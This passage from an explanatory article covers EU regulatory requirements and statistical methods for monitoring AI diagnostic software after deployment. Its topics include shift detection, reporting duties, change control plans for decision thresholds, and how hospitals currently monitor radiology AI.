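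- Article 84 requires a surveillance plan. An alarm from a shift test would start the investigation that the plan describes.
- Articles 85 and 86 cover the reports, which would record each shift and what the manufacturer did about it.

If the manufacturer takes corrective action, it must inform the authorities and the notified body, the independent organisation that assesses devices for the European market. Koch and colleagues stress that many shifts will need no correction. The manufacturer first has to find out what caused the shift, such as a new camera or a different population, and whether performance has suffered. They consider the manufacturer better placed than an outside auditor to run the tests, because it already has the software and expertise. It still needs access to patients' images from the hospitals, which raises data protection questions.

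Changing a threshold after approval is more delicate because it changes the sensitivity and specificity on which the approval rests. Koch and colleagues point to *predetermined change control plans* in the United States, in which a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it will make and how it will test them. Such a plan could include a rule for moving the threshold when local prevalence changes. The regulator would then assess the rule once, instead of assessing a separate threshold for every hospital. The manufacturer would have to show that the rule works with an estimated prevalence, and it could not do so from the experiments in which the prevalence was supplied.

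Hospitals seem to lag behind these requirements. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, they often rely on informal feedback from staff, occasional audits and reports of harm. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology programs into use and has recently begun to monitor them more closely. They found few published accounts of practical experience.

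*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls for formal statistical tests instead. It proposes detecting a change in prevalence by comparing true labels from before and after deployment. It mentions BBSE as an option when new labels are unavailable, but notes that such methods have their own assumptions and limitations. Testing true labels avoids the label-shift assumption and requires fewer patients, but each patient needs a diagnosis. A manufacturer could therefore test the outputs continuously and collect diagnoses after an alarm, and also at fixed intervals because some harmful changes do not affect the outputs.
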